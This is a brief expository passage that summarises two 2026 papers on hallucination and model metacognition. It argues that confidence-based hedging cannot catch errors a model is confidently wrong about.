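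A model can express doubt only about errors it can detect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) conjectures that models may never separate truths from errors perfectly, so a model that abstained whenever it might be wrong would also withhold many right answers. The paper proposes that models instead answer and express as much doubt as they have. This preserves the right answers, but models will still state some errors without hedging because they have no internal doubt about them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports this concern. In its experiments, whether an answer was correct did not help predict abstention once the researchers had accounted for the model's confidence, so a model that is confidently wrong will neither hedge nor abstain.
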